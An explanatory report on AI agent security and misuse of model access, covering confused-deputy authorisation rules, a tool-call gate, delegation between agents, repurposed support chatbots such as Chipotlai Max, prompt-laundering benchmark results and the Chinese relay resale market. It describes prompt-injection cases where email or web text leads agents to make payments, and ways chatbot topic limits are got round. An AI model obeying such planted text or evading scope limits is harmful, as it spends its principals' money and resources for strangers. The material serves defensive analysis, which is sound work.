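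Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and its tools. The operator lists the permitted tools, the approved recipients and the highest permitted amount, and ScopeGate rejects any call outside these limits. For tools that need it, ScopeGate also requires a key from outside the model, to limit repeated payments. No language model takes part in the decision, and nothing a model has written may enter the operator's lists, because an instruction that corrupted the request could then corrupt the lists too.

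In a simulated payment service, GPT-4o mini and another cheap model attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials. ScopeGate blocked every attempt, which is unsurprising because the attacker's account was not on the list and the models could not change the list. The tests were more useful for finding mistakes in the program. An early version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value computers use for undefined results, because comparing this value with the ceiling never shows it to be too high.

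### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the confused deputy for agents in terms of a set of permissions, R. A pair such as (user, calendar) belongs to R if the user may access the calendar. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for an authenticated user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

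An agent can be allowed to access a resource that the person asking is not allowed to access. For example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. She has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent shows her the salaries, it has used its own permissions when it should have used hers.

The Instagram attack met both parts of the condition, since the attackers had no right to the accounts and the recovery tool could reset the passwords. But the definition also assumes that the system has already authenticated the user, and a recovery tool has to act before the user's identity is established. Instructing the tool to act with the user's permissions would not have helped Meta, because if it had mistaken the attacker for the owner, it would have acted with the owner's permissions.

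Siu and colleagues treat hidden instructions as a different attack, indirect prompt injection, in which an instruction from an unauthenticated source, such as a web page, causes an action that does not serve the user's task. Mellafe Zuvic and Surapani and colleagues also call this a confused deputy. Both uses make sense, but the wrong person is the user in the salary example and whoever wrote the text in an injection, where the user may have every right to the resource.

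It is hard to define which outside instructions an agent should follow. Siu and colleagues imagine a cooking assistant that orders the ingredients for a recipe and obeys a line on the recipe page that reads "use payment method ending in 9876". They count this as a security violation because text on a website determined which card was charged. Yet their formal rule makes an exception for instructions from unauthenticated sources whenever the resulting action serves the user's task. They agree that this purchase does, so the rule as written would allow it. They included the exception so that an assistant could follow harmless instructions, such as an oven temperature. The rule applies to the purchase as a whole, but the danger is in one detail, the choice of card, just as the danger in a refund is in who receives it.

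### When one agent instructs another

Surapani and colleagues trace how a request can gain authority as it moves between agents. A user authorises an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One email asks for a payment, and the orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential for the payment service, so it makes the payment. The service can verify the credential but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

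The formal condition detects this if the finance agent treats the orchestrator as its user, because the finance agent is allowed to pay invoices and the orchestrator is not. It can miss the problem if the finance agent instead treats the person who set the task as its user, because that person may be the company's treasurer, who has full rights to pay invoices but had not asked anyone to pay one. To catch the problem, the finance agent would need to check what the treasurer had asked for as well as who she was.

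This kind of information can be lost without an attacker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text summary that is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. The framework recommends passing such requests as forms with fixed fields, so that the booking agent can see that a field is empty and ask. A form could also carry the limit that was lost in the invoice task, if its designer had included a field for it and the payment service refused any request that left the field blank.

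A finance agent that runs on a language model is unlikely to notice the problem by itself. According to the same framework, developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt, and a message from another agent arrives as a prompt. The framework therefore recommends checking permissions again at every privileged action and giving no weight to the fact that another agent sent the request. The check must use current permissions, because someone may have withdrawn one during a long task.

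The payment service could make that check itself if each request included information about both the agent and the user. Surapani and colleagues find that existing access controls from Amazon, Google and Microsoft can restrict the kinds of tool an agent may call, but the service at the end of the chain receives the agent's identity and not the limits that a person set for the task. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. More than 40 percent of the servers offered tools without even requiring callers to authenticate.

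Dantuluri and Sundi also audited the authorisation rules of MCP and three frameworks. They ran a test in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. None of the three frameworks had a built-in way to confine an agent to what someone had delegated to it, which agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's finding for LangGraph. MCP offered partial protection, for example by tying an access token to one server, but had no rule for narrowing permissions as one agent delegates to another.

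Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed along a single bearer credential that covered everything, an attacker who controlled one sub-agent could perform all 8,100. When each delegation carried only the permissions for the sub-task, the attacker could perform an average of 1.5. The researchers work for a company that sells this kind of protection, and the gap is this large mostly because of the set-up, since a larger environment would have produced a larger ratio. The more useful result is that under narrow delegation, the number of actions available to an attacker depends on the sub-task and no longer grows with the size of the company. An attacker who takes over the finance agent while it holds permission to pay one invoice can still misuse that permission.

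An orchestrator that is not allowed to make payments may not need to persuade an existing finance agent to make one, because it can create a new finance agent and instruct it to pay. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that this can happen only in systems that let agents launch others. Under the take-grant rules, the orchestrator could pass on only rights that it already held. The attack therefore needs a platform that gives new agents rights that their creator lacks, for example by issuing payment credentials to any agent labelled "finance". On such a platform, the right to create a finance agent amounts to authority to pay, even though the orchestrator's listed permissions don't include payment.

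The framework warns that agents can keep running with their permissions after the orchestrator that launched them has stopped. It recommends passing every shutdown down the chain and giving each agent a fixed lifespan.

### The overlap rule

Siu and colleagues propose that the agent handle the salary request with the user's permissions. A common version of this allows an action only if both the agent and the user may perform it. This is safer than letting the agent act as the user, because an agent that manages a director's calendar does not also gain access to her bank account.

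The rule works well for the personnel database. An ordinary employee isn't allowed to read every salary, so the agent refuses her request even though it has that permission itself. A manager who is allowed to see her own team's salaries would receive only those.

The overlap rule works badly for services that exist to do what customers cannot. No customer has permission to move money out of a company's account, so a refund agent under this rule could never issue a refund. Companies already use such agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions Harmony, a service agent with refund authority at the broadcaster SiriusXM. The rule would also have stopped Hardy's compiler from recording its usage statistics.

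The rule can also be too permissive, as with the treasurer's invoices. She and the finance agent are both allowed to make payments, so a payment that a stranger requested by email falls within the overlap of their permissions.

| Request | May the user do it directly? | Result under the overlap rule | Desirable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for everyone's salaries | No | Refused | Refused |
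| A customer asks for a refund on her own order | No | Refused | Allowed |
| A customer asks for a refund on someone else's order | No | Refused | Refused |
| A locked-out owner asks for a password reset | No | Refused | Allowed |
| Text in an email asks the treasurer's agent to pay | Yes | Allowed | Refused |

The agent has the necessary permission in each row. The rule gives the same result for both refund requests, because the customer has no permission to make either payment herself.

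A company can avoid this by defining rights in more detail. Suppose a ferry operator sells a customer a $40 ticket and then cancels the sailing. She has no right to use the payment system, but the operator can record that she has a right to one refund of up to $40, on that order, to the card she paid with. The overlap between the agent's permission to issue refunds and her right to this one is then exactly the payment the operator wants to allow, and it excludes other customers' orders.

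ScopeGate can enforce most of these conditions, but setting the same refund limit for every customer would be too crude. If the operator set it at $200 to cover the most expensive tickets, the customer with a $40 ticket could try to talk the agent into paying her $200. The operator would have to load her limit from the order record before the conversation began and prevent the model from changing it afterwards. The comparison missing in Meta's case is a simple version of the same check, in which the only approved destination is the address on the account.

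Finer rights work only where the company can write down its policy in advance. A ferry operator may want its agent to compensate a family that missed a wedding because the ferry was late, but no order record contains the right amount. Surapani and colleagues suggest that a person approve high-risk actions such as payments, but they warn that people who get too many requests approve them mechanically. The operator could instead let the agent decide claims below, say, $20 and accept that some will be false. If 1,000 customers a month could each collect $20 by inventing a story, the operator could lose $20,000 a month. It would also need to limit the number of claims per customer.

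The treasurer's agent would need permissions limited to the task at hand. An agent permitted only to read this month's invoices couldn't make payments, even if the treasurer is allowed to. But people seldom state their requests so exactly. If a language model converts "deal with the invoices" into a list of permissions, text in an invoice may influence that list.

Checks of this kind apply when a model calls a tool. ScopeGate does not restrict the text an agent writes to a customer, and customers can use that text for purposes unrelated to refunds or ferries.

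## Customer-service chatbots used as free general-purpose models

A company can keep its chatbot away from payments and customer records and still give every visitor free access to a general language model, because that model generates the chatbot's replies. In 2026, two programmers used Pepper, the support chatbot of the American restaurant chain Chipotle, to power a free coding agent.

### Chipotlai Max

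Chipotle launched the chatbot Pepper on Facebook Messenger in 2020 to take orders. It runs on Amelia, a conversation system from IPsoft. In March 2026, Nishant Hooda, whose company sells tools for testing chatbots, posted an exchange in which Pepper answered coding questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported later that month that Chipotle had stopped Pepper from holding irrelevant conversations. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, had the same weakness, and someone on X recommended it as a way to use Anthropic's Claude for free.

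Chipotle's first fix either did not last or did not cover every route to the chatbot. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, the developer Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its servers and wrote a program that did the same. Rob Dezendorf then connected Pepper to a copy of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and published the result as Chipotlai Max.

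The coding agent connects to Pepper through an adapter, a small program like the one that could turn the ferry website's chat window into a model API. The adapter translates the agent's requests into customer messages and Pepper's replies into a standard API format. Once someone has written the adapter, anyone with a copy can use it with other tools that accept that format.

Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project started as a joke and that he hoped Chipotle would propose a marketing collaboration. He thinks it became popular because programmers want more AI than they can afford. The coding agent Claude Code, for example, starts at $20 a month. His project page invited others to do the same with the chatbots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia.

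Chipotle quickly changed its product so that the method no longer worked. It had not sued Dezendorf by early June, and Gizmodo quotes no comment from the company. A day after Gizmodo's article, *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quoted the project page's description of Pepper as "still live", but the page may have been out of date.

### Why a restaurant's chatbot could write code

Conventional software does only what it was programmed to do, so a web form for ferry timetables can return only timetables. A language model can already write Python and translate contracts, so a developer who uses one to build a timetable chatbot has to stop it from doing those things. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change in the developer's role from implementing abilities to restricting them.

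The usual restriction is a system prompt, text that the company places ahead of the customer's message, such as an instruction to discuss only menus, opening hours and rewards. The model processes the instruction and the customer's message together, and no other program enforces the instruction. Pepper's behaviour suggests that it was restricted in this way. In early 2025, the Chinese social network Rednote hurriedly added a translation feature for Americans arriving from TikTok, and users similarly got the feature to carry out other tasks.

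Pepper was also open to anyone, with no account required. Companies choose this deliberately, because a customer with a question about a burrito will not register to ask it. As a result, the company has no lasting record of who each user is, so it cannot tie a limit or a ban to a user's identity.

Companies already have elaborate access controls, but these protect data. Lockhart points out in *They Charge for Guac but Give Away AI* that such controls never come into play with Chipotlai Max, because its users did not ask for any restricted files. They wanted only inference, the computing work a model does to produce an answer. In an access matrix, the cell for "visitor" and "chatbot" contains the right to chat, and a request for Python code uses the same right as a question about opening hours. The formal condition for a confused deputy is not met, since the user is allowed to use the resource.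 Neither the matrix nor the condition can express what the visitor may use the chatbot for.

A check meant to prevent free use of the model also has to run earlier, before the model generates an answer. A company can keep a salary secret by inspecting the chatbot's finished answer and withholding it, but it still has to pay for generating that answer.

The web hosting company Vercel charges about $2 for a million ordinary web requests, while a single prompt to an agent on a leading model can cost $2, according to its *Protecting against token theft*. A request to a support chatbot costs much less. In April 2026, attackers sent up to 1,300 requests a minute to the chatbot for Vercel's own documentation, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. At that rate, the bill would have exceeded $10,000 a day, or slightly more than half a cent per request.

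### Legal opinions

Some people online suggested that Chipotlai Max violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against unauthorised access to protected computers. The lawyers Gizmodo interviewed thought this very unlikely, because Pepper is free and public. Joseph DeMarco, who specialises in cybercrime, said nobody had guessed a password or hacked anything, and compared the project to taking too many free samples at a Costco cheese display.

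A claim for breach of contract looks more plausible. Chipotle's terms forbid users to modify its services except as reasonably necessary for the services' intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, said that rerouting the chatbot into a coding tool does not serve customer support. But she thought Chipotle would struggle to prove damages, since the service is public and the activity hardly affects Chipotle's costs.

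Lev-Aritz saw more risk in Dezendorf's invitation to copy the method. The invitation is evidence of intent, which could support a case under the 1986 act after all, and each new company targeted has a reason to sue. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that what he did was "definitely not legal", a harsher judgement than either expert gave.

The comparison with cheese samples depends on the number of requests. A programmer who sent 1,000 requests a day would cost the company about $5 a day at the price implied by Vercel's figures. Traffic on the scale of the attack on Vercel would cost about 2,000 times as much, even though each request would be just as harmless.

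### Counting the projects

Chipotlai Max is an unusual member of a large group. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, identified 513 open-source projects that turn free access to a language model into an independent API. To count, a project must offer its own API to other programs, respond to requests by querying a service's model for free through the website or app that the service provides for its users, and return the model's answers through the API.

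The definition excludes projects that rely only on paid subscriptions, APIs sold to developers or models that people run themselves. It also excludes authorised repackaging, permitted free use, and attacks meant only to run up a company's bill. The study therefore does not cover most of the paid trade in model access.

Hou and colleagues began by examining 100 projects by hand, of which 76 met the definition. They then searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and collected 5,032 more candidates. Of these, 1,216 offered a suitable API. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to trace how requests moved through the code, which narrowed the list to 767. Checking whether the model was really free narrowed it to 510. They reviewed all 510 by hand and rejected three. In a random sample of 100 rejected candidates, they found two that belonged in the count. If that sample is representative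 of the roughly 4,500 rejects, the search missed about 90 projects.

The projects contain 1,588 paths to 64 services. A path is one route through the code from a project's API to a service, so a project that returns the same answers in two formats can have two paths. After the researchers merged such variants, 682 paths remained. They read the code but did not test whether each path still worked, and the 64 services include Pepper, which Chipotle had changed months earlier.

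Most of the projects (93.0 percent) date from 2026, and the number created each month rose from 41 in July to 91 in September. Some of this growth is copying, since 283 projects contain code history older than the project itself. The search also missed projects that had already disappeared, which makes the recent share look larger. Most projects attract little interest, with a median of one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, while ten projects have 89 percent of all the stars.

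Few of the 64 services are support chatbots. Just over half of the projects use at least one of four general chat websites (DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT). Visitors to these sites may ask about almost anything, so a topic filter would not help. The companies instead restrict how people reach the model and how much they use it. On 304 paths (19.1 percent), the code can choose among several accounts, so one API can draw on several free allowances. The code does not show how many users supply more than one account.

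Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could obtain, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one relevant practice, such as automated access, account sharing or redistribution. Chipotle's terms prohibit redistribution but do not mention automated access. The three conditions in the definition are purely technical, so a project can meet them without breaking any explicit rule, though the terms suggest that this is rare.

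### How well applications keep to their purpose

Zhang and colleagues tested how far specialised applications would go beyond their purpose. They chose the 50 most popular applications on each of four platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze, and were able to test 199. They sorted the applications into 20 categories, such as education and weather, and gave each one tasks from other categories, plus ten common-knowledge questions, such as how many seasons a year has. GPT-4o judged whether each answer completed the task. Human volunteers checked a sample of its judgements and agreed with 94 percent.

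The study's main figure is 178 potentially affected applications (89 percent), those that completed at least one malicious task, usually after the researchers had reworded the request to get past the model's safety training. For free general use, the more relevant figure is the 144 applications (72 percent) that could do tasks from at least 15 categories. Even that figure overstates the money at stake, because 49 of the 144 were on the GPT Store, whose users already have access to ChatGPT.

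Twenty-seven applications failed to answer the common-knowledge questions, and they rarely did other tasks outside their category. One only led users through a ten-question IQ test. Another returned a picture no matter what the user typed. Others checked whether each message was on topic, but these checks were easy to get around when the model itself did them.

When Zhang and colleagues added explicit limits to loosely written prompts, applications performed between 5 and 80 percent fewer out-of-scope tasks, depending on the platform and the model. One application on Baidu's AgentBuilder performed 15 of 21 types of out-of-scope task before the change and 3 after it. However, 43 percent of 11,176 published prompts on AgentBuilder contained no limits.

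*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested each underlying model in 21 roles, such as scheduling medical appointments, with detailed instructions on what to answer and what to refuse. Each model received questions that belonged to the role, plain off-topic questions, and off-topic questions that another model had rewritten to look like part of the job. For example, a scheduling assistant may refuse to convert 8 and 2/4 into an improper fraction, but convert it when the message presents the calculation as part of a compliance audit. The rewritten question looks permitted but gets the same forbidden answer, which Lei and colleagues call "prompt laundering".

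| Model | Genuine questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates, so a model cannot score well by refusing every request. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 3.3 scored 54.

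These models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies can now buy better ones. But a support chatbot answers many simple questions, so a company has good reason to use a cheap model, as Vercel did. The results for the cheaper models may therefore be more useful. Models with high scores can also fail. Lei and colleagues got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question by disguising it further.

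Answering one disguised question can also make a chatbot more likely to answer another. As a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 69 percent of disguised questions in a fresh conversation, but only 3 percent after it had already answered one.

### What the remedies cost customers

Ian Jacobs, an analyst interviewed by CX Foundation, advises companies to enforce a chatbot's scope in the product and not only in the prompt. One way is to have a separate filter classify each message before it reaches the main model. Lockhart recommends this because the company then avoids paying for the main model to read and refuse a message. A filter will also reject some messages from genuine customers. Lockhart's sample instructions tell a restaurant's chatbot to refuse translation requests, which could shut out someone who needs the allergen list in Spanish.

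Lei and colleagues measured this trade-off for a simpler remedy, in which the company follows every customer message with a reminder to the model to go back to its original instructions. With Llama 3.3, refusals of disguised questions rose from 4 to 85 percent, while acceptance of genuine questions fell by only about one percentage point. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals rose from 37 to 94 percent, but acceptance of genuine questions fell from 97 to 57 percent.

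Suppose a ferry company's chatbot runs on Flash-Lite and receives 10,000 genuine questions and 10,000 disguised ones a day, and each answer costs half a cent. The reminder would prevent about 5,650 unwanted answers a day, saving at most $28, but it would also turn away about 4,000 more genuine questions. The company would do better to pay for the unwanted answers, unless their number grew enormously.

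A fixed workflow is harder to misuse. The ferry company could use the model only to pick out two ports and a date from the customer's message, and let ordinary software look up the sailing. A programmer would gain nothing from connecting a coding agent to this chatbot. But a passenger who asks whether she can board with an electric wheelchair would get no useful answer, so the company would need staff to handle such questions. A milder measure is to limit the length of messages and replies. Most customers would not notice the limit, but it would hinder coding agents, which often have to send long files and conversation histories.

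A smaller model makes each stolen answer cheaper for the company and less useful to the person who takes it, which raises the discount, in the terms used for other conversions. It may not make misuse less likely. Several of the small models that Lei and colleagues tested were especially bad at refusing, and the attackers on Vercel's chatbot were content with a small model. Customers with complicated problems would also get worse help.

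Requiring people to log in would let the company limit each user. Lockhart expects many customers to leave rather than create an account and confirm an email address to find out how many calories are in a meal. Vercel says attackers will register throwaway accounts if the answers are valuable enough. Some websites instead give each visitor's browser a temporary guest access token, but this is a bearer credential, so a script with a copy of it can use it too.

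Limits on anonymous visitors have a similar weakness, because the company has to recognise a visitor before it can count her messages. The requests in the April attack came through so many home internet addresses that a limit per address could stop almost none of them. A cap on the chatbot's total spending would work without identifying visitors, but once attackers had used up the day's budget, genuine customers would lose the chatbot too.

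Vercel's preferred remedy is to check every message for signs that a script sent it. Suppose passing a check costs an attacker 5 cents, and each answer is worth half a cent to him. If the company checks only at the start of a conversation, he breaks even after ten answers and profits from every later one. If it checks each message, he loses 4.5 cents every time. This argument holds only if the check stays expensive to pass. Vercel sells such a check, which in April blocked more than 10,000 requests within minutes, and traffic was back to normal within a day.

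This remedy barely affects customers who type their own questions, because they see no puzzle and need no account. But Vercel warns that blocking every automated visitor also blocks AI assistants such as ChatGPT. If a passenger asks her own agent to find out when the last ferry leaves, the check will block the agent unless the company has chosen to allow it.

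## The resale market for AI model access

The programmers who connected Chipotle's chatbot to a coding agent gave the result away. Other people charge for a similar service, mostly in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models. They collect accounts meant for individual customers and sell strangers access to them, usually far below the official price.

### The relay and its suppliers

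Chinese developers call such a service a transfer station. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes it as a server outside China that forwards a customer's request to the provider through one of the station's own accounts and passes back the answer. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and needs no foreign payment card. The provider sees the station's account and address, not the customer's. Aggregators such as OpenRouter forward requests in the same way, but legitimately, under contracts with the providers.

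Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, divides the trade into four layers. At the top, merchants register accounts in bulk and sell virtual payment cards. Below them, account pools combine dozens or hundreds of accounts behind one connection and switch accounts when the provider closes one. Relays, also called transfer stations, add a website, billing and customer support for the buyers, who form the bottom layer. Many operators run both a pool and a relay. A pool can use any product that gives access to a model, so some of the supply comes from applications such as support chatbots without strict limits.

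The buyers include professors, students, hobbyists, software companies and smaller resellers who repackage the access for individual customers. Some cannot buy from the provider, and others just want a lower price.

Estimates of the market's size vary in quality. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites a single occupant of a Beijing office building for the claim that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) gives a third-hand figure of tens of thousands of such businesses nationwide. The best count is of relay servers. The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning, and later more than 80,000, as Markovic (2026) reported in September in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. There are probably fewer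 businesses than servers, because one operator can run several. Most of the first 10,867 ran a program called sub2api, while almost every relay that Lenhard examined ran one of two others, so probably neither survey covers the whole market. Willison (2026) describes the two programs in Lenhard's survey as legitimate products, which companies can also use to distribute requests among their own accounts.

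*Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude account bans, reports, citing Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, that 5 to 7 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. This gives a rough idea of the money involved in resale, since it covers every kind of breach and leaves out usage that nobody paid for, such as free credit.

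### Why the chain survives account bans

When a seller relies on one account, closing it cuts off all the buyers at once. Pooling accounts removes this weakness. If a pool has 200 accounts and the provider closes one, the pool loses half a percent of its capacity and customers' requests go through the other 199.

Qian adds that almost nobody runs the whole chain, and most participants own one or two links and never deal with the rest. When a provider shuts down a relay, the merchants who supplied its accounts still have stock and its customers still want access, so a replacement can open within hours. The 26 commercial sponsors listed on sub2api's project page illustrate this division of labour. Fifteen sell model access through relays, seven sell connections through home internet addresses, two sell accounts, one carries relay traffic and one resells image and video generation.

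Snyder's count of the parties to a transfer is a poor guide to how hard a transfer is in the resale market, because each party sells to strangers at a posted price, so nobody has to recruit anyone.

Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The cost of a ban to a reseller depends on what was left in the account. If the reseller sells usage at a tenth of the official price, losing an account with $50 of free credit left costs it $5 in sales. A ban in the first week of a $200 subscription costs much more, because the reseller has already paid for the month.

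Some genuine customers also lose their accounts. Anthropic upheld 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals it received, or about 11 percent. The share of mistaken bans among all 11.4 million could be higher or lower, because most people who lost an account did not appeal. 袁 describes a Chinese user who worried for more than a year that Anthropic would detect his location, then lost his account because the system classified him as under 18.

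Bans and monitoring are also supposed to stop dangerous uses of a model, and both depend on linking behaviour to a person. A relay mixes many people's requests in one account and can spread one person's requests across several accounts. Qian points out that someone planning serious harm could use the same service as a student looking for a cheap coding assistant.

### Where the cheap usage comes from

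According to Qian, usage that officially costs $1 usually sells for 1 yuan, a discount of about 86 percent at 7 yuan to the dollar. The ten cheapest relays that Lenhard tracked in June had median discounts between 94.1 and 97.8 percent. One package of $3,333 in Anthropic usage cost 425 yuan, or about $61. Lenhard gives this rate as 13 cents per dollar of usage, but it is actually 0.13 yuan, or slightly under 2 cents.

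Resellers who bought at the official price would lose money on every sale at these rates, so they look for usage that the provider gives away or sells cheaply for a limited purpose. Anthropic gives new API accounts $5 of credit so that developers can try its models, and merchants register accounts in bulk to collect it. Subscribers sell monthly allowance they do not need. Universities and companies receive discounts intended for their own students and staff. 华尔街见闻's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, a Chinese business report, describes employees of large technology firms who connect their employer's very cheap access to a private relay and recruit sales agents.

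Resellers can also profit from flat-rate subscriptions. Anthropic's Max plan costs $200 a month for any amount of use up to a limit, while API customers pay for each text token. According to the relay-market blog gogoduck912, the plan's full allowance would cost thousands of dollars through the API. A reseller can split one plan among 20 customers, paying $10 for each customer's share, and the group will use it far more of the time than one person would. 华尔街见闻 puts the profit margin on price differences like these at more than 50 percent, at least before competition set in. By May, a price war had cut profits and small operators were leaving the market.

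The rest of the resold access comes from fraud. Some operators open accounts with stolen payment cards, and others pay by card and reverse the charge after using the service. Thieves also take API keys from legitimate developers. An API key is a bearer credential, which means anyone who holds it can use it. A stolen session token, the access token that keeps a user logged in, often works the same way. The identity-management company Okta notes that whoever holds such a token is effectively logged in.

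Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has seen attackers add an exposed key to a transfer station within minutes. Charges reached nearly a million dollars before the victims stopped the misuse, and the victims had little chance of recovering the money. Unit 42 argues that many relays depend on stolen credentials because nobody can profit by buying at full price and selling at a discount, but relays can also get access below full price through free credit and flat subscriptions. Unit 42's cases probably overstate the share of theft, because clients call the firm in after something has been stolen. Qian considers that share difficult to verify.

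### One $100 credit

A service called Poison Claude shows how a single permission can be turned into money. To attract new customers, Amazon's AWS was offering them $100 of credit in July 2026 that they could spend on AI models, including Anthropic's, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Poison Claude's operators said on their website that they pooled accounts with such credit and charged their own customers 5 to 15 percent of the official price per text token, depending on the model. Buyers paid in cryptocurrency and received a key for Poison Claude's server.

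Okta documented the service in August. A configuration mistake had revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta thinks the accounts probably came from fraudulent registrations, though it did not observe anyone creating them.

A reseller who sells all of a $100 credit takes in $5 to $15, a discount of 85 to 95 percent. The credit is free, but registering or buying the account costs something, and the trade is profitable only if that cost is less than the $5 to $15. For each account, Amazon supplies $100 of service at list price and gains no real customer, so its loss, measured at list price, is roughly 7 to 20 times the reseller's income.

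A high discount on resold access does not prove that a restriction is working. By the definition of fungibility, a credit that loses 85 to 95 percent of its value when exchanged for cash is a poor substitute for money, but it is just as useful to the buyer. If the relay is honest, the buyer gets the same answers from the same model that the account holder would have got, for any task. The price is low because the competing sellers paid little or nothing for the credits, and because the service might disappear or cheat the buyer. In this market, the restriction to one customer has failed completely, and the discount mostly benefits the buyer.

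Having to sell at a discount also deters only people who would lose something by selling. Someone who paid $100 for the credit would not sell it for $10, but someone who got it free gains $10 by selling it.

Larger credits work the same way. Ecomagent, another service Okta examined, attributes its low prices to start-up credits. Anthropic gives start-ups $25,000 to $100,000 in credit, and Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000. At a tenth of face value, a $25,000 credit is worth $2,500 to a reseller. Unlike automatic sign-up credit, these credits require an application, which gives the provider a chance to examine the applicant.

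### Cheaper models and stored conversations

Chinese developers use the phrase "one fish, three meals" for the three ways operators make money. The first is the markup on access. The second is answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. The customer sees only text labelled with the expensive model's name. This substitution stretches the operator's supply and makes the advertised discount misleading. A customer who pays $10 for $100 of usage, but receives answers from a model that officially costs a fifth as much, gets $20 of usage, which is a 50% discount instead of the advertised 90%.

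Customers may also pay more than necessary for text tokens. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. When a relay moves a customer to another account, the customer loses the stored text and pays the full rate for it again. Qian suspects that some operators do this on purpose, but an outsider cannot tell deliberate switching from ordinary account switching.

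The operator's third source of profit is its customers' conversations. All requests and answers pass through its server, including the code and working files that a coding agent sends, and these records could help train another model. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, defines distillation as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. Many developers do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic prohibits using its models' output to train competitors. In February, Anthropic accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

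Qian acknowledges that it is unverified whether relay operators systematically sell their logs, and to whom. Her evidence is that Chinese developers say it happens, and that collections of Claude's reasoning circulate online without a clear source. Her later statement in the same article that such data "demonstrably enters downstream markets" is stronger than this evidence supports. She also argues that prices of 5 or 10 percent are possible only with income from logs. Poison Claude makes that doubtful, because an operator with free credit can charge 5 percent and still profit.

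Traffic measurements do not settle the question either. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent Anthropic's API 81 gigabytes in eight days and received 1.4 gigabytes back. Its researchers considered this consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the contents of the traffic. Coding agents that resend long files with each request could produce the same imbalance.

### An audit of three resellers

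The evidence for substitution is better. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call shadow APIs, services that sell indirect access to commercial models in restricted regions without disclosing where they get it. They found 17 in the code behind 187 academic papers. The researchers, most of them at the CISPA security research centre in Germany, then bought access to eight models from each of three services and tested the 24 combinations between September and December 2025. They only identified the other 14 services, although Qian reports that they audited all 17.

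Researchers gave the same questions to the resold models and the official ones, three times each. On MedQA, a set of American medical licensing exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official API and about 37 percent through the resellers. The drop was nearly the same for all three resellers.

The researchers also tried to identify each model from its answers to a fixed set of questions, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 combinations (46 percent) failed. In a trial with models the researchers ran themselves, the method wrongly flagged an honest service 3 percent of the time. At that rate, false alarms would explain fewer than one of the eleven failures on average.

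| Model sold | Reseller | Model that the answers resembled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5 |

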